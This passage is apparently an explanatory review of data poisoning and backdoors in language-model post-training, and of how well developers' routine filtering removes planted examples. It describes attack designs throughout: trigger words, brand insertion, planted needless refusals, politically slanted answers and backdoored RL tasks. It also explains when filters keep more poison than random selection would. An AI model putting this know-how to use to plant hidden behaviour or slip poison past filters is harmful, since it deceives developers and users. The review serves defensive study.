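# Does routine quality filtering of post-training data also protect against data poisoning?

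## What is post-training data, and how could someone poison it?

Post-training turns a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers gather the data from public datasets, hired annotators, user conversations and the output of other models. Before training, they remove duplicates, badly written answers, harmful text and questions that also appear in the tests they use to grade the model.

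Data poisoning means deliberately planting training examples that make the finished model behave as an attacker wants. The planted behaviour, or payload, may be a slanted opinion or a habit of writing insecure code. If the payload appears only when a prompt contains a particular word, topic or situation (the trigger), the model has a backdoor. Such a model will behave normally in any test that leaves out the trigger.

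Developers designed routine cleaning to catch the results of carelessness, such as rushed annotations, junk web pages and test questions accidentally included in the training set. But an attacker can write examples that are spelled properly, answer the question and comply with content policies. Some planted examples are still low quality, and routine cleaning removes those along with other bad data. How much protection it gives therefore depends on what the poisoned examples look like and where they enter.

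### Three kinds of data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of an instruction, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and an example answer. The model learns to produce answers like the example. Preference data has two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. For example, the prompt might ask for an email declining a wedding invitation, and the label might favor a warm email over a curt one. A reinforcement-learning (RL) task consists of a problem and a way of scoring attempts, such as "What is 17 × 24?" and the reference answer 408. The model has no answer to imitate, so it tries many times, and training strengthens whatever led to 408.

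Few developers publish such data in full, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two reasoning models, the smaller of which trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL tasks. People wrote some of the prompts. About 83,000 of the SFT prompts come from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with chatbots, and another 6,800 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Other models wrote most of the answers. In each preference pair, a large model wrote one answer and a much weaker model wrote the other, and the large model's answer was labeled as preferred without any human comparison. The developers scored the RL tasks using reference answers in mathematics, test cases in programming, rule checks for precise instructions, and a language model as judge for general chat.

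Developers of the big commercial models disclose much less detail. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose twelve kinds of information about their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets in its filing. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, both companies gave broad categories instead: public information, non-public data from partners, user data with an opt-out, human-made training data and synthetic data. These categories cover training as a whole, so they do not show how much of each goes into post-training. Apart from the partners' data, they match the sources in the open recipe fairly well.

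### Where an outsider gets in

Public datasets give outsiders the most opportunity to poison post-training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, hosts more than 100,000 datasets. Some collections invite contributions from anyone. An attacker's influence depends on which parts of each example the developer keeps. For ordinary chat, the *Olmo 3* team took only the prompts from WildChat and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers, so a conversation planted there would have contributed only its prompt. For mathematics, the team kept the existing worked answers from a public dataset, OpenThoughts3, wherever they were complete. OpenThoughts3 supplied roughly 753,000 examples, a third of the SFT set, and anyone able to tamper with it beforehand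 could have controlled whole examples, including the answers.

The same holds for RL tasks. The *Olmo 3* team took the test cases for some programming problems directly from two public collections, so an outsider could in principle have shaped both the problem and its scoring. An attacker may not even need to influence the scoring. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor with 200 RL tasks, about 2% of the training set, without changing the reward checker.

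Outside the developer, annotators and data vendors have the most control over each example, because they may write the instruction, the answer and the label. Crowdsourcing gives strangers the same control, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that volunteers can sign up anonymously for some annotation projects.

Chatbot users have the narrowest access. If the developer trains on user feedback, users choose the prompt and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred such interactions were enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model false facts and insecure coding habits, with almost no change in its general abilities. The study simulated the feedback pipeline and did not attack a live product, whose operators might weigh or discard votes in ways outsiders cannot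 inspect.

A developer that uses answers generated by other models depends on whoever trained those models and on the data they used, even though such answers look safest because no outsider types them. Outsiders often cannot tell which models the developer used. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's public training-data summary for that model, notes that Anthropic lists neither the models that generate its synthetic data nor the services from which it collects user data.

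Researchers differ in how much power they assume the attacker has, and their results are hard to compare without keeping track of these assumptions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: adding training examples, editing the model's weights directly, distributing a tampered add-on module, and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. Adding examples is the most common assumption in the literature, and the only one of the four that developers would naturally counter by cleaning their own post-training data. An attacker with this kind of access does not see the victim model's weights or run the training.

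Attackers also differ in what they know. Li and colleagues divide this into knowledge of the task and data, of the training set-up, and of the defences. Fendley and colleagues observe that many studies assume the attacker knows the training procedure, which makes it possible to rehearse the attack. That assumption is generous for a closed commercial model but realistic for an open recipe, where the attacker can also know the filters because the developers publish them. The defender usually starts without knowing the trigger or any of the poisoned examples.

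### Measuring an attack and a filter

The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset that is poisoned. Fifty planted examples among 10,000 make a rate of 0.5%. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. If it does so on 150 of 200 prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 75%. Researchers need to compare this rate with that of an unpoisoned model, which might show the same behaviour by accident on 10 of the 200 prompts.

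The percentage of poisoned examples can be misleading when datasets differ in size. Two hundred planted examples are 2% of a set of 10,000 but only 0.02% of a set of a million, which sounds harmless. Hillel and colleagues cite recent work that found the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that holds generally, adding more clean data does not reduce the danger as much as one would hope.

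A detector has two rates of its own. Take the 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones again, and suppose a detector flags 40 of the 50 and also 199 of the 9,950 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate 2%, which looks respectable. Yet of the 239 examples it throws out, five in six are good data, and ten poisoned examples stay in. (The share that stays in is the survival rate.)

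In an early experiment, reported in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put 100 poisoned examples into a training set of roughly 5,000, then discarded the examples whose answers a partly trained model predicted worst. Removing half of the poison required dropping 6.3% of the data, including a little over 5% of the clean examples. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 92.8% with the same number of poisoned examples and no filter, and the model lost three points of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

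### The attacks of 2023

Fendley and colleagues trace the poisoning of deep neural networks to a 2017 demonstration that used digital stickers on pictures of stop signs. Three papers in 2023 applied poisoning to instruction tuning, the form of SFT that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Wan and colleagues chose "James Bond" as an arbitrary trigger. They planted negative texts that mentioned him, labelled "positive", in five of the ten datasets they used to train a model. The trained model then treated hostile or unfavourable texts about James Bond as positive across thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, some as different from film reviews as hate speech detection. The poison spread to these tasks through the same ability to generalise that makes instruction tuning useful.

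*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced AutoPoison, an attack that has no trigger. Its two payloads, mentioning a restaurant chain and refusing harmless requests, were meant to show up in everyday answers. The experiments poisoned 1% to 10% of 52,000 examples. In the main experiments, larger models picked up the brand mention more readily than small ones. However, at poisoning rates of 5% or lower, Llama 2, the newest model in the comparison, resisted better than two older models of similar size.

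The third paper, *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), put the poison where few people would have looked, in the task instructions. It altered the instructions attached to some of the texts, as a crowdworker who writes instructions could, and left the texts and their labels unchanged. A poisoning rate as low as 1% was enough to plant a backdoor.

All this work used models that are small or old by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to current assistants. The variety of the poisons is more likely to carry over, and it affects what a filter has to look for.

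### Five kinds of poison, by what shows in the data

Researchers tend to classify attacks by the trigger (a fixed word or a whole topic) or by whether the labels are correct. In a "clean-label" attack, a human labeller would agree with every label. For judging filters, it is more useful to ask what a careful reader of the dataset could notice, because neither distinction determines what a cleaning step would come across. The term "stealthiness" is too ambiguous to help, since Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use it for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up only a small part of the data.

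1. *Odd text.* The example contains something no ordinary writer would put there. A film review reads "The plot dragged cf and the ending fell flat", where the stray "cf" is the trigger. Many early attacks used exactly this one. Nonsense in the answer belongs here too, as when a request for a summary gets the single word "lantern".

2. *A poor fit between answer and instruction.* Each half reads well, but they do not belong together. Someone asks how long to boil an egg and gets a stock apology that the assistant is unable to help. Wrong labels are of this kind, so it also covers a preference pair that marks the curt wedding email as the better one, or an RL task in which 17 × 24 is 407.

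3. *Open harm.* The text itself breaks a content policy. A customer asks where a parcel is, and the answer insults him. Toxic text was one of the payloads that Xu and colleagues tried.

4. *A pattern across many examples.* A question about baking gets a good answer that happens to recommend Bluebird butter. Nobody would object to one such answer. Five hundred of them, always Bluebird, amount to an advertising campaign, but only somebody who looks at the five hundred together can tell. The brand mentions in AutoPoison are the model for this: between 520 and 5,200 answers, depending on the poisoning rate, each of them readable and more or less to the point.

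5. *Nothing a reader would notice.* Suppose that a model with a fondness for one football team writes ten thousand correct sums, and that a second model, trained on the sums, comes to favour the same team. A reader would find arithmetic in every example and arithmetic in the whole pile.

An attack can belong to more than one kind, depending on how the data is checked. AutoPoison's refusals are an example. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* scored how closely each answer matched its instruction in meaning, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Clean examples averaged 0.62. A stock refusal pasted under every instruction scored 0.04, which any crude check would catch. Refusals written to suit each question scored 0.59, almost the same as clean data, although a person would still find it strange to read a polite refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly.

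An attacker would presumably prefer the later entries on the list, if they work as well as the earlier ones. The 2023 results conflict on that point. Wan and colleagues found that concealment made the attack less effective. Its success rate was only 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples and 77.6% with 400, still lower than with 100 wrongly labelled ones. Xu and colleagues found the reverse. Their attack succeeded in 21.9% of cases on average over four datasets when they inserted "cf" into the instruction, and in 95.4% when they used an instruction that read naturally and suited the task.

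## What cleaning do developers say they do?

The most detailed accounts of data cleaning come from developers who publish their models' weights with a report on the training. Their recipes share a few steps. They use simple rules to remove malformed, repetitive or overlong examples, and a language model to grade or check much of the rest. They also compare the data with benchmark questions to remove leaked test material (decontamination). Some also remove copies and near-copies within the training data (deduplication).

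Developers were already taking these steps in 2024. Meta described how it scored Llama 3's post-training examples for quality and difficulty and removed those that nearly repeated others in meaning. The Allen Institute for AI checked the data for its Tülu 3 models for overlap with benchmarks. The 2026 recipes use the same tools but differ greatly in how much data they remove.

### What the filters look for

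*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes how the company cleaned SFT data drawn from open datasets, synthetic text and records of users' sessions. First, rules removed examples with endless repetition, harmful content or personal information. Next, specialised models picked out examples that mixed languages unnaturally. StepFun then compared the rest with benchmarks, masking the digits so that a test question with changed numbers would still match. About 871,000 examples remained, but StepFun does not give the number it started with, so outsiders cannot work out how strict the filters were.

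Of these steps, only the rule against harmful content is meant to filter answers by their possible effect on a user. It might well remove the reply that insults a customer who has lost a parcel. The other steps are for privacy, readability and fair testing.

StepFun added checks for particular subjects. For programming, it removed answers in which a model falsely claimed to have searched the web. For tool use, it ran every candidate session in a real environment and kept only those that worked. For science, it used only questions with a single, determinable answer.

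The chip maker NVIDIA, which also trains open models, reports filtering for similar problems. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used a content-safety classifier to screen the answers to unsafe prompts. It also used a model to paraphrase tasks and vary their formats, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to assess text) checked that each variant kept the original intent, followed the format and had consistent reasoning. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA translated English examples into other languages and removed those that came out in the wrong language. It found that, after translation, answers often no longer matched the format their prompts asked for.

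The newest report in the series, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), covers Super, a larger model that can also read images, and Lightning, a smaller model that handles only text. NVIDIA used filters to find ambiguous questions, invented labels or values, unfinished reasoning and fruitless self-correction in Super's image data. For text, it dropped every reasoning answer shorter than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because it wanted long solutions with many steps. It took most of the safety data from an earlier model and added material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on demographic bias.

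Most of the faults on these lists are typical of language models, such as repeating themselves, switching languages or misreading a chart. It makes sense to check for them because models wrote so many of the answers. The answers that recommend Bluebird butter would have none of these faults.

One routine step does come close to addressing a known attack. The two Chinese research institutes behind *ZGCM-1* (2026), a small open model, filtered all refusals separately. They wanted to remove needless refusals, which make an assistant annoying, and keep those that safety requires. Needless refusal was also one of the two behaviors that AutoPoison tried to instill, so this filter at least covers the kind of response that the attack would add.

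### How much the filters remove

Amazon's researchers removed very little of their data. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, using the records as published. They converted everything to one format, repaired broken tags and incomplete endings, dropped records with no answer to learn from, and capped the length at 120,000 tokens. They then compared the examples with benchmarks and removed 4,187, fewer than one in 2,000. Of these, 3,321 came from a single synthetic dataset of terminal commands.

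No step in this SFT pipeline grades the answers, which leaves quality control, and whatever protection comes with it, to people outside the company. That may be reasonable, because the publishers of the 17 datasets often did their own filtering and the resulting model performs well.

The *ZGCM-1* team was much stricter. It first used rules to catch missing turns, wrong speaker labels, repeated answers, leaked prompt templates and garbled reasoning. A model calibrated on human-graded examples then scored each remaining example for educational value, logical soundness, coherence, factual consistency and compliance with safety rules. The team sorted the examples into tiers, prioritizing the best, sending doubtful ones for further checks and discarding those it considered noisy, uninformative or high-risk. It decontaminated the data near the end, after settling the mixture of subjects. The process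 removed about half of the raw candidates, and the final SFT set had 4.92 million examples.

To find out whether this was worthwhile, the team trained the same base model on three versions of one pool:

| Version of the pool | Examples | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Format and structure checks only | about 2.08 million | 67.78 |
| Doubtful examples also removed | about 1.83 million | 67.98 |
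| Only the strictest tier kept | about 1.15 million | 68.83 |

The team concludes that quality matters more than volume, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the average scores. One reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, rose by ten points between the first version and the third. The average of the other five fell by about 0.8 points, mainly because one of the two programming tests dropped six points. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can discard 45% of its data without much harm to the model overall.

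It also shows that developers judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and looking at its benchmark scores. A backdoor would rarely affect those scores, so a filter that let every poisoned example through could still be judged the best.

For *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba collected science and mathematics questions from well-known public datasets and asked a large model whether each question was valid and unambiguous. Deduplication left about two-thirds of the questions, or roughly 10 million. After decontamination and the writing of new answers, 7.2 million examples remained. The team selected 2.2 million of these for training, favouring long answers because length is an easy-to-measure sign of difficulty. These figures imply that there were about 15 million questions before deduplication, in which case only about one in seven reached the final set.

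Yet the team deliberately left wrong answers in. When an answer disagreed with the reference, the team let the model that wrote it try once more, and kept the second answer even if it was also wrong. They had found that removing wrong answers made the trained model worse, and they cite the same finding from OpenThoughts, another public dataset. Developers who build a filter to improve performance will drop it when it hurts performance, even if it is the step that someone concerned about security would most want to keep.

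### Who writes the answers

*Rufus-Air* and *Logics-STEM* differ even more in their use of published answers than in their filters. For *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues wrote no new answers, so their training set consists of text that outsiders published. Other companies' models, including several from DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot, generated much of that text. For *Logics-STEM*, Xu and colleagues at Alibaba had one of the company's Qwen models answer every question again, which would have discarded any planted answer.

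NVIDIA did the same for part of its data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it kept the mathematics and science problems from an earlier model and had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, write new solutions. NVIDIA did this to improve reasoning, and the report describes it as a change of teacher. Replacing the solutions may also remove more text written by outsiders than any of the filters do, but it makes NVIDIA dependent on Moonshot's model.

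Relying on a model to check its own work raises a related problem. In one part of the same project, the model that generated image-tool sessions also judged whether the free-form answers matched the references, and NVIDIA required a reported confidence of at least 0.90. In another part, a model scored its own translations from 0 to 100, and those below 75 went back for rewriting. NVIDIA acknowledges that such a judge may favour its own translations. This bias can occur without any tampering, and a model that had been tampered with would probably be no better at judging its own output.

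Recordings of programming agents at work include material from another group of outsiders, the people who write the software that the agents work on. The *ZGCM-1* team started with 318,115 recorded sessions that it could not check by running the code. It rejected 36,878 in the first filtering step, nearly all because they contained private file paths, and some because they contained text that looked like passwords or keys. It then scored the rest and kept the top 30,000, with no more than 800 from any one software repository.

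The team set that limit to avoid relying too heavily on a few repositories. It also stops the owner of a single repository from supplying more than 2.7% of this part of the data, which makes it one of the few routine steps that restrict a supplier instead of inspecting the text. It would be a weak defence against poisoning, because an attacker could spread examples over several repositories, and Hillel and colleagues needed only a few hundred poisoned interactions, though in a different kind of training.

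### Cleaning tasks for reinforcement learning

Developers check RL tasks differently, because a faulty task can teach a model to cheat. Reflection, an American company, describes its approach in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with its first open-weight model. Reflection gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million.

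Quality, for Reflection, meant "tasks that have zero noise in their rewards". The instructions had to be complete, the premise sound and the scoring consistent, and a model had to be unable to earn the reward without solving the problem. Programming tasks went through several checks:

1. The tests had to fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution was in place.
2. LLM judges looked for instructions that gave away the solution, tests that did not match the instructions, and commands that merely pretended to run a test.
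3. A stricter review asked whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass.

Reflection kept filtering after training had begun. A judge inspected the solutions that passed their tests and cancelled the credit for those that relied on cheating. When Reflection saw a new way of cheating, it removed the tasks that made the cheating possible.

These checks would probably catch crude sabotage, such as a test that accepts any answer. They would be less effective against the attack by Guo and colleagues, which did not change the reward checker.

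Developers also select tasks by difficulty. If a model solves a problem every time, or never, it learns nothing from further attempts. Reflection removed both kinds of problem, and Chang and colleagues did the same in most of their RL stages. *ZGCM-1* mentions removing problems that the model already solved often. StepFun discarded trivial problems, as well as prompts that contained images or external links or lacked a unique final answer. Difficulty filters depend on the model being trained, so someone planting tasks in a public collection could not be sure which ones would pass.

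Reflection's *Beam* report describes vendors' tasks as "high-quality and high-difficulty, but expensive". The company found that open-source tasks needed extensive filtering, which suggests that it trusted vendors more, at least to do careful work. Its account of how it selected tasks does not discuss whether vendors might be dishonest.

### The recipes side by side

The table lists the steps in these recipes and in *Olmo 3*. A dash means that information about a step is missing, and the developer may still perform it.

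| Recipe | Data | Rules and automatic tests | Checks by a model | Duplicates | Benchmark overlap | Amount removed or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | SFT | Repetition, harmful content, personal information | Mixed languages | – | Yes | 871,000 kept; starting number not given |
| *Rufus-Air* (Chang and colleagues) | SFT | Broken format, missing answers, excessive length | – | – | Yes | 9.01 million kept; 4,187 removed for overlap |
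| *ZGCM-1* | SFT | Missing turns, leaked templates, garbled reasoning | Quality, factual consistency, safety | Repeated answers | Yes | About half of candidates removed |
| *Logics-STEM* (Xu and colleagues) | SFT | Runaway repetition | Validity of the question | Exact and near copies | Yes | 2.2 million kept from roughly 15 million |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | SFT and earlier stages | Short reasoning, secrets | Faults in image questions and answers | – | Yes, before post-training | – |
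| *Beam Model Technical Report* | RL tasks | Tests before and after the solution | Clear instructions, sound tests | Exact and near copies | Yes | Nearly 1 million kept from several million |
| *Olmo 3* | Mid-training | Correct answers to generated puzzles | Quality of web pages | – | Yes | More than 60,000 removed for one benchmark |

Decontamination is the only step that appears in every row of the table. Developers have a strong motive to do it, because a model's test score is unreliable if the model has already seen the questions. Decontamination compares training data with a known list of texts, and a poisoned example will match that list only by accident.

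The descriptions also vary in detail. The *Step 3.5 Flash* report mentions "harmful content" only as an item in a list, while Chang and colleagues count the matches for each benchmark. These descriptions are not a sound basis for ranking the recipes by safety, because a company may run a strict content filter and not think it interesting enough to describe.

### Cleaning before post-training

The last row of the table covers "mid-training", a phase that many developers now insert between the bulk of pre-training and post-training. They use some of the same kinds of data in it as in post-training. *Olmo 3* reports adding instructions and worked reasoning to the mid-training mix, which improved every benchmark group measured. *ZGCM-1* describes rewriting instruction data as ordinary text for the same purpose. Planted examples could therefore reach a model before the post-training filters run.

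The *Olmo 3* team concentrated its decontamination on this phase because research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. In popular public collections, the team found complete validation or test sets, often with the benchmark's text pasted into a template. Some of this material was included deliberately, since the makers of Flan, one of the collections, had built it from benchmark data. Even a respected dataset can contain a lot of unwanted material that goes unnoticed until somebody searches for it. The team found this material because it knew the exact text to look for, which a defender looking for poison normally does not.

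*Apertus* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a poisoning experiment in which the developers planted a backdoor in their own pre-training data. They wrote 50 short conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a nonsense string, and the assistant replies in German. They added each conversation to the corpus twice. They chose a harmless payload that later training could easily overwrite, and they wanted to know whether it would survive realistic post-training that never reinforced it.

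Developers say the cleaning steps in the table are meant to improve answers, keep tests fair, protect privacy, enforce a content policy, or produce rewards that a model cannot cheat. None of them mentions a malicious supplier when explaining these steps. Companies may have defences they prefer not to describe, particularly since publishing a detector helps attackers avoid it. The safest conclusion is that these steps were built for other purposes, and that any protection they give against poisoning is a side effect that would have to be measured.

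### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their data private usually publish a few sentences about cleaning. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentioned deduplication and classification. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 described filtering for quality, reducing personal information and using classifiers to keep out harmful material. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro listed deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering.

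These passages list the same types of cleaning as the open recipes, but without the numbers. They cover training data in general, so they don't show which filters Anthropic, OpenAI or Google applies to a vendor's answers or to users' votes. An outsider also cannot tell whether "classification" means a detector of toxic language, a grader of educational value or a test for tampering.

Disclosure laws have done little to change this. One of the twelve items in California's AB 2013 is relevant, since it requires a developer to state whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a company can comply by saying that it filters for quality and safety.

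The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template for that summary has questions about how they respect copyright holders' objections and remove illegal content, but none about poisoning. Companies must also keep technical documentation of their cleaning and filtering methods and any measures to detect unsuitable data sources. The EU's AI Office can obtain this documentation, but it is not public. The Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to take appropriate measures against data poisoning.

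### What official guidance recommends

Government security agencies treat cleaning as part of the defence against data poisoning. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries published guidance on AI data security that lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks. Its recommendations include checking for anomalies before training and "sanitizing" the data by filtering, sampling and normalising it. Some of this overlaps with what the open recipes already do.

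The guidance also advises developers to record where each dataset came from, use digital signatures for trusted revisions, and verify with checksums that nobody has altered the files since. These measures would reveal tampering with a public dataset after its release. They don't help if the publisher planted the poison, because the poisoned files would still have valid signatures and checksums.

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST also lists sanitising training data as a way to reduce poisoning. NIST explains that poisoned examples typically differ from ordinary ones, so a developer can find and remove them before training. That assumption fits a film review with a stray "cf" in it much better than it fits AutoPoison's tailored refusals, which matched their instructions almost as closely as clean answers did.

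## When does a filter reduce the threat, and when does it only shrink the dataset?

The *ZGCM-1* team discarded about half of its candidate examples, while Chang and colleagues removed fewer than one in 2,000 for benchmark overlap. Neither figure shows how much poison the filtering would have removed. Deleting half of a dataset at random also deletes about half of the poison, so the poisoning rate stays roughly the same. Judging a filter requires knowing how often it keeps poisoned examples and how often it keeps clean ones.

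### Survival rates and enrichment

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, combine these two rates into a single number, the enrichment factor. Let r be the poisoning rate before filtering, S_p the survival rate of poisoned examples and S_c the survival rate of clean ones. A dataset of N examples contains rN poisoned and (1 − r)N clean examples. The filter keeps S_p × rN of the poisoned ones and S_c × (1 − r)N of the clean ones, so the new poisoning rate is

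r S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c)

Dividing this by the old rate, r, gives the enrichment factor:

E = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c)

E is the share of the poison that the filter keeps, divided by the share of the whole dataset that it keeps.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples includes 100 poisoned ones, and a filter keeps 2,000 examples in total. If 5 poisoned examples survive, E is 5% divided by 20%, or 0.25, and the poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.25%. If 20 survive, E is 1, and the filter has done no better than random selection. If 60 survive, E is 3, and the poisoning rate triples to 3% even though the filter removed 40 poisoned examples.

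Stricter filters can raise the poisoning rate more. A filter that keeps 90% of the data can raise it by a factor of at most 1.11, even if it keeps every poisoned example. One that keeps 15% can raise it by a factor of up to 6.67. Ren and colleagues observed that value with one scorer, which means that the filter kept every poisoned example.

When poison is rare, E is close to the ratio S_p / S_c. Ren and colleagues found that this ratio was off by a median of 22% at poisoning rates of 9% to 10%, so the full formula is safer. Under the full formula, a bad filter helps a small supplier of poison at least as much as a large one. With S_p at 60% and S_c at 10%, E is 4.0 if poison makes up 10% of the pool and 5.7 if it makes up 1%.

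The filter that Wan and colleagues tried was fairly good by this measure. It kept half of the poison and about 94% of the data, so its E was 0.53.

Whether S_p or E is the relevant measure depends on what the developer would have done without the filter. For developers who would have trained on everything, S_p shows how much the filter reduces the poison in the training data. Others can train on only, say, 10,000 examples from a much larger pool. Without the filter, they would pick 10,000 at random, so a filter with an E above 1 gives them more poisoned examples than the random pick would.

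### Seven attacks and one quality filter

*Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) gives enough figures to calculate both numbers for a real filter. The attack makes a model answer questions on a chosen topic as if the user had added an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question about the topic with an answer that another model wrote when given that instruction, but the instruction does not appear in the data.

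The team put 520 such examples into Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,002 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. Six of the seven attacks slanted answers for or against Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. The seventh made the model add a harmless but pointless print command to Python code.

As a defence, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the high scorers. They took the prompt and cut-off from AlpaGasus, a project that aimed to train a better model on less data, so this is a routine quality filter rather than one designed to detect poison. It kept between 9,139 and 9,260 examples each time, including nearly 18% of the clean ones. In the table, the survivors, S_p and E are calculated from the reported dataset sizes and poisoning rates. The next two columns give the share of test answers that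 showed the slant or the print command, and the last gives the team's verdict on the filtered model.

| Attack | Survivors of 520 | S_p | E | Clean model | Poisoned model, no filter | Poisoned model, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 3 | 0.6% | 0.03 | 6.0% | 72.0% | Comparable to clean model |
| Print command | 6 | 1.2% | 0.07 | 0% | 39.6% | Comparable to clean model |
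| For OpenAI | 12 | 2.3% | 0.13 | 82.0% | 97.0% | Comparable to clean model |
| Against Biden | 14 | 2.7% | 0.15 | 0% | 44.5% | Comparable to clean model |
| Against abortion | 64 | 12.3% | 0.70 | 10.0% | 32.0% | Weaker, not gone |
| For abortion | 83 | 16.0% | 0.90 | 35.5% | 73.0% | Weaker, not gone |
| For Biden | 106 | 20.4% | 1.14 | 82.5% | 93.0% | Weaker, not gone |

Yan and colleagues conclude that filtering greatly reduces the poisoning rate. It did so for four attacks, but in the two attacks about abortion the rate fell by only 30% and 10%. In the attack that flattered Biden the rate rose, because the filter removed 414 of the 520 flattering answers but a slightly larger share of the clean ones.

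An answer that flatters a politician by describing his record selectively can be correct in every sentence, so it can still score well for accuracy, and the judge had no instruction to look for flattery. The clean model already gave favourable answers about Biden 82.5% of the time, so a few hundred more would hardly have looked odd. A print command unrelated to the programming task is an obvious fault, and the judge let only six of those through.

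But flattery can't be the whole explanation, since only 12 flattering answers about OpenAI survived, while 64 hostile ones about abortion did. The topic seems to matter at least as much as the direction of the slant. Many questions about abortion have no accurate answer for a judge to compare with. OpenAI was a young company, and Yan and colleagues point out that models' training data contained relatively little about it, so the model that wrote the poisoned answers may have got facts wrong. In that case, the filter removed the slanted answers because of their factual errors. The team did not test this, and a better-informed model might have written answers that passed.

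### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

When the poison was flattering answers about Biden, filtering cut the number of poisoned examples from 520 to 106 but slightly raised their share of the data, and the attack became weaker. If only the share mattered, the attack should have become slightly stronger. This evidence is thin, because the attack had added only 10.5 percentage points before filtering, and because a model fine-tuned on a fifth of the data presumably goes through fewer training steps.

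Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the question on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a twentyfold difference that hardly changed the result.

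Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to post-training. In one, Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another, GPT-3.5 learned to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

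The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs did grow slightly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted curves in which this number rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. Extending the curves from 100,000 examples to nine million raises it by less than 10%. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so this extension is a guess.

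The number of poisoned examples needed varied. For GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 examples, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. Llama mostly lost a backdoor if all the poisoned examples came at the start of training and a long stretch of clean data followed. Training a poisoned GPT-3.5 on another 100 examples that answered German questions in English reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

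Other payloads need different numbers of poisoned examples. With 26, Yan and colleagues raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, but the print command had no effect until there were about 260. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on single tasks, used only ten poisoned examples to plant years, places and people's names in the answers. Some of the attacks that planted years succeeded more than three-quarters of the time, though the average success rates on two of the tasks were only 22% and 12%.

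### When clean data helps and when it hurts

In the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, the clean data that grew a hundredfold was largely unrelated to the attack. For Llama, it consisted of harmless instructions. The researchers always included as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, so the ratio between the two stayed constant.

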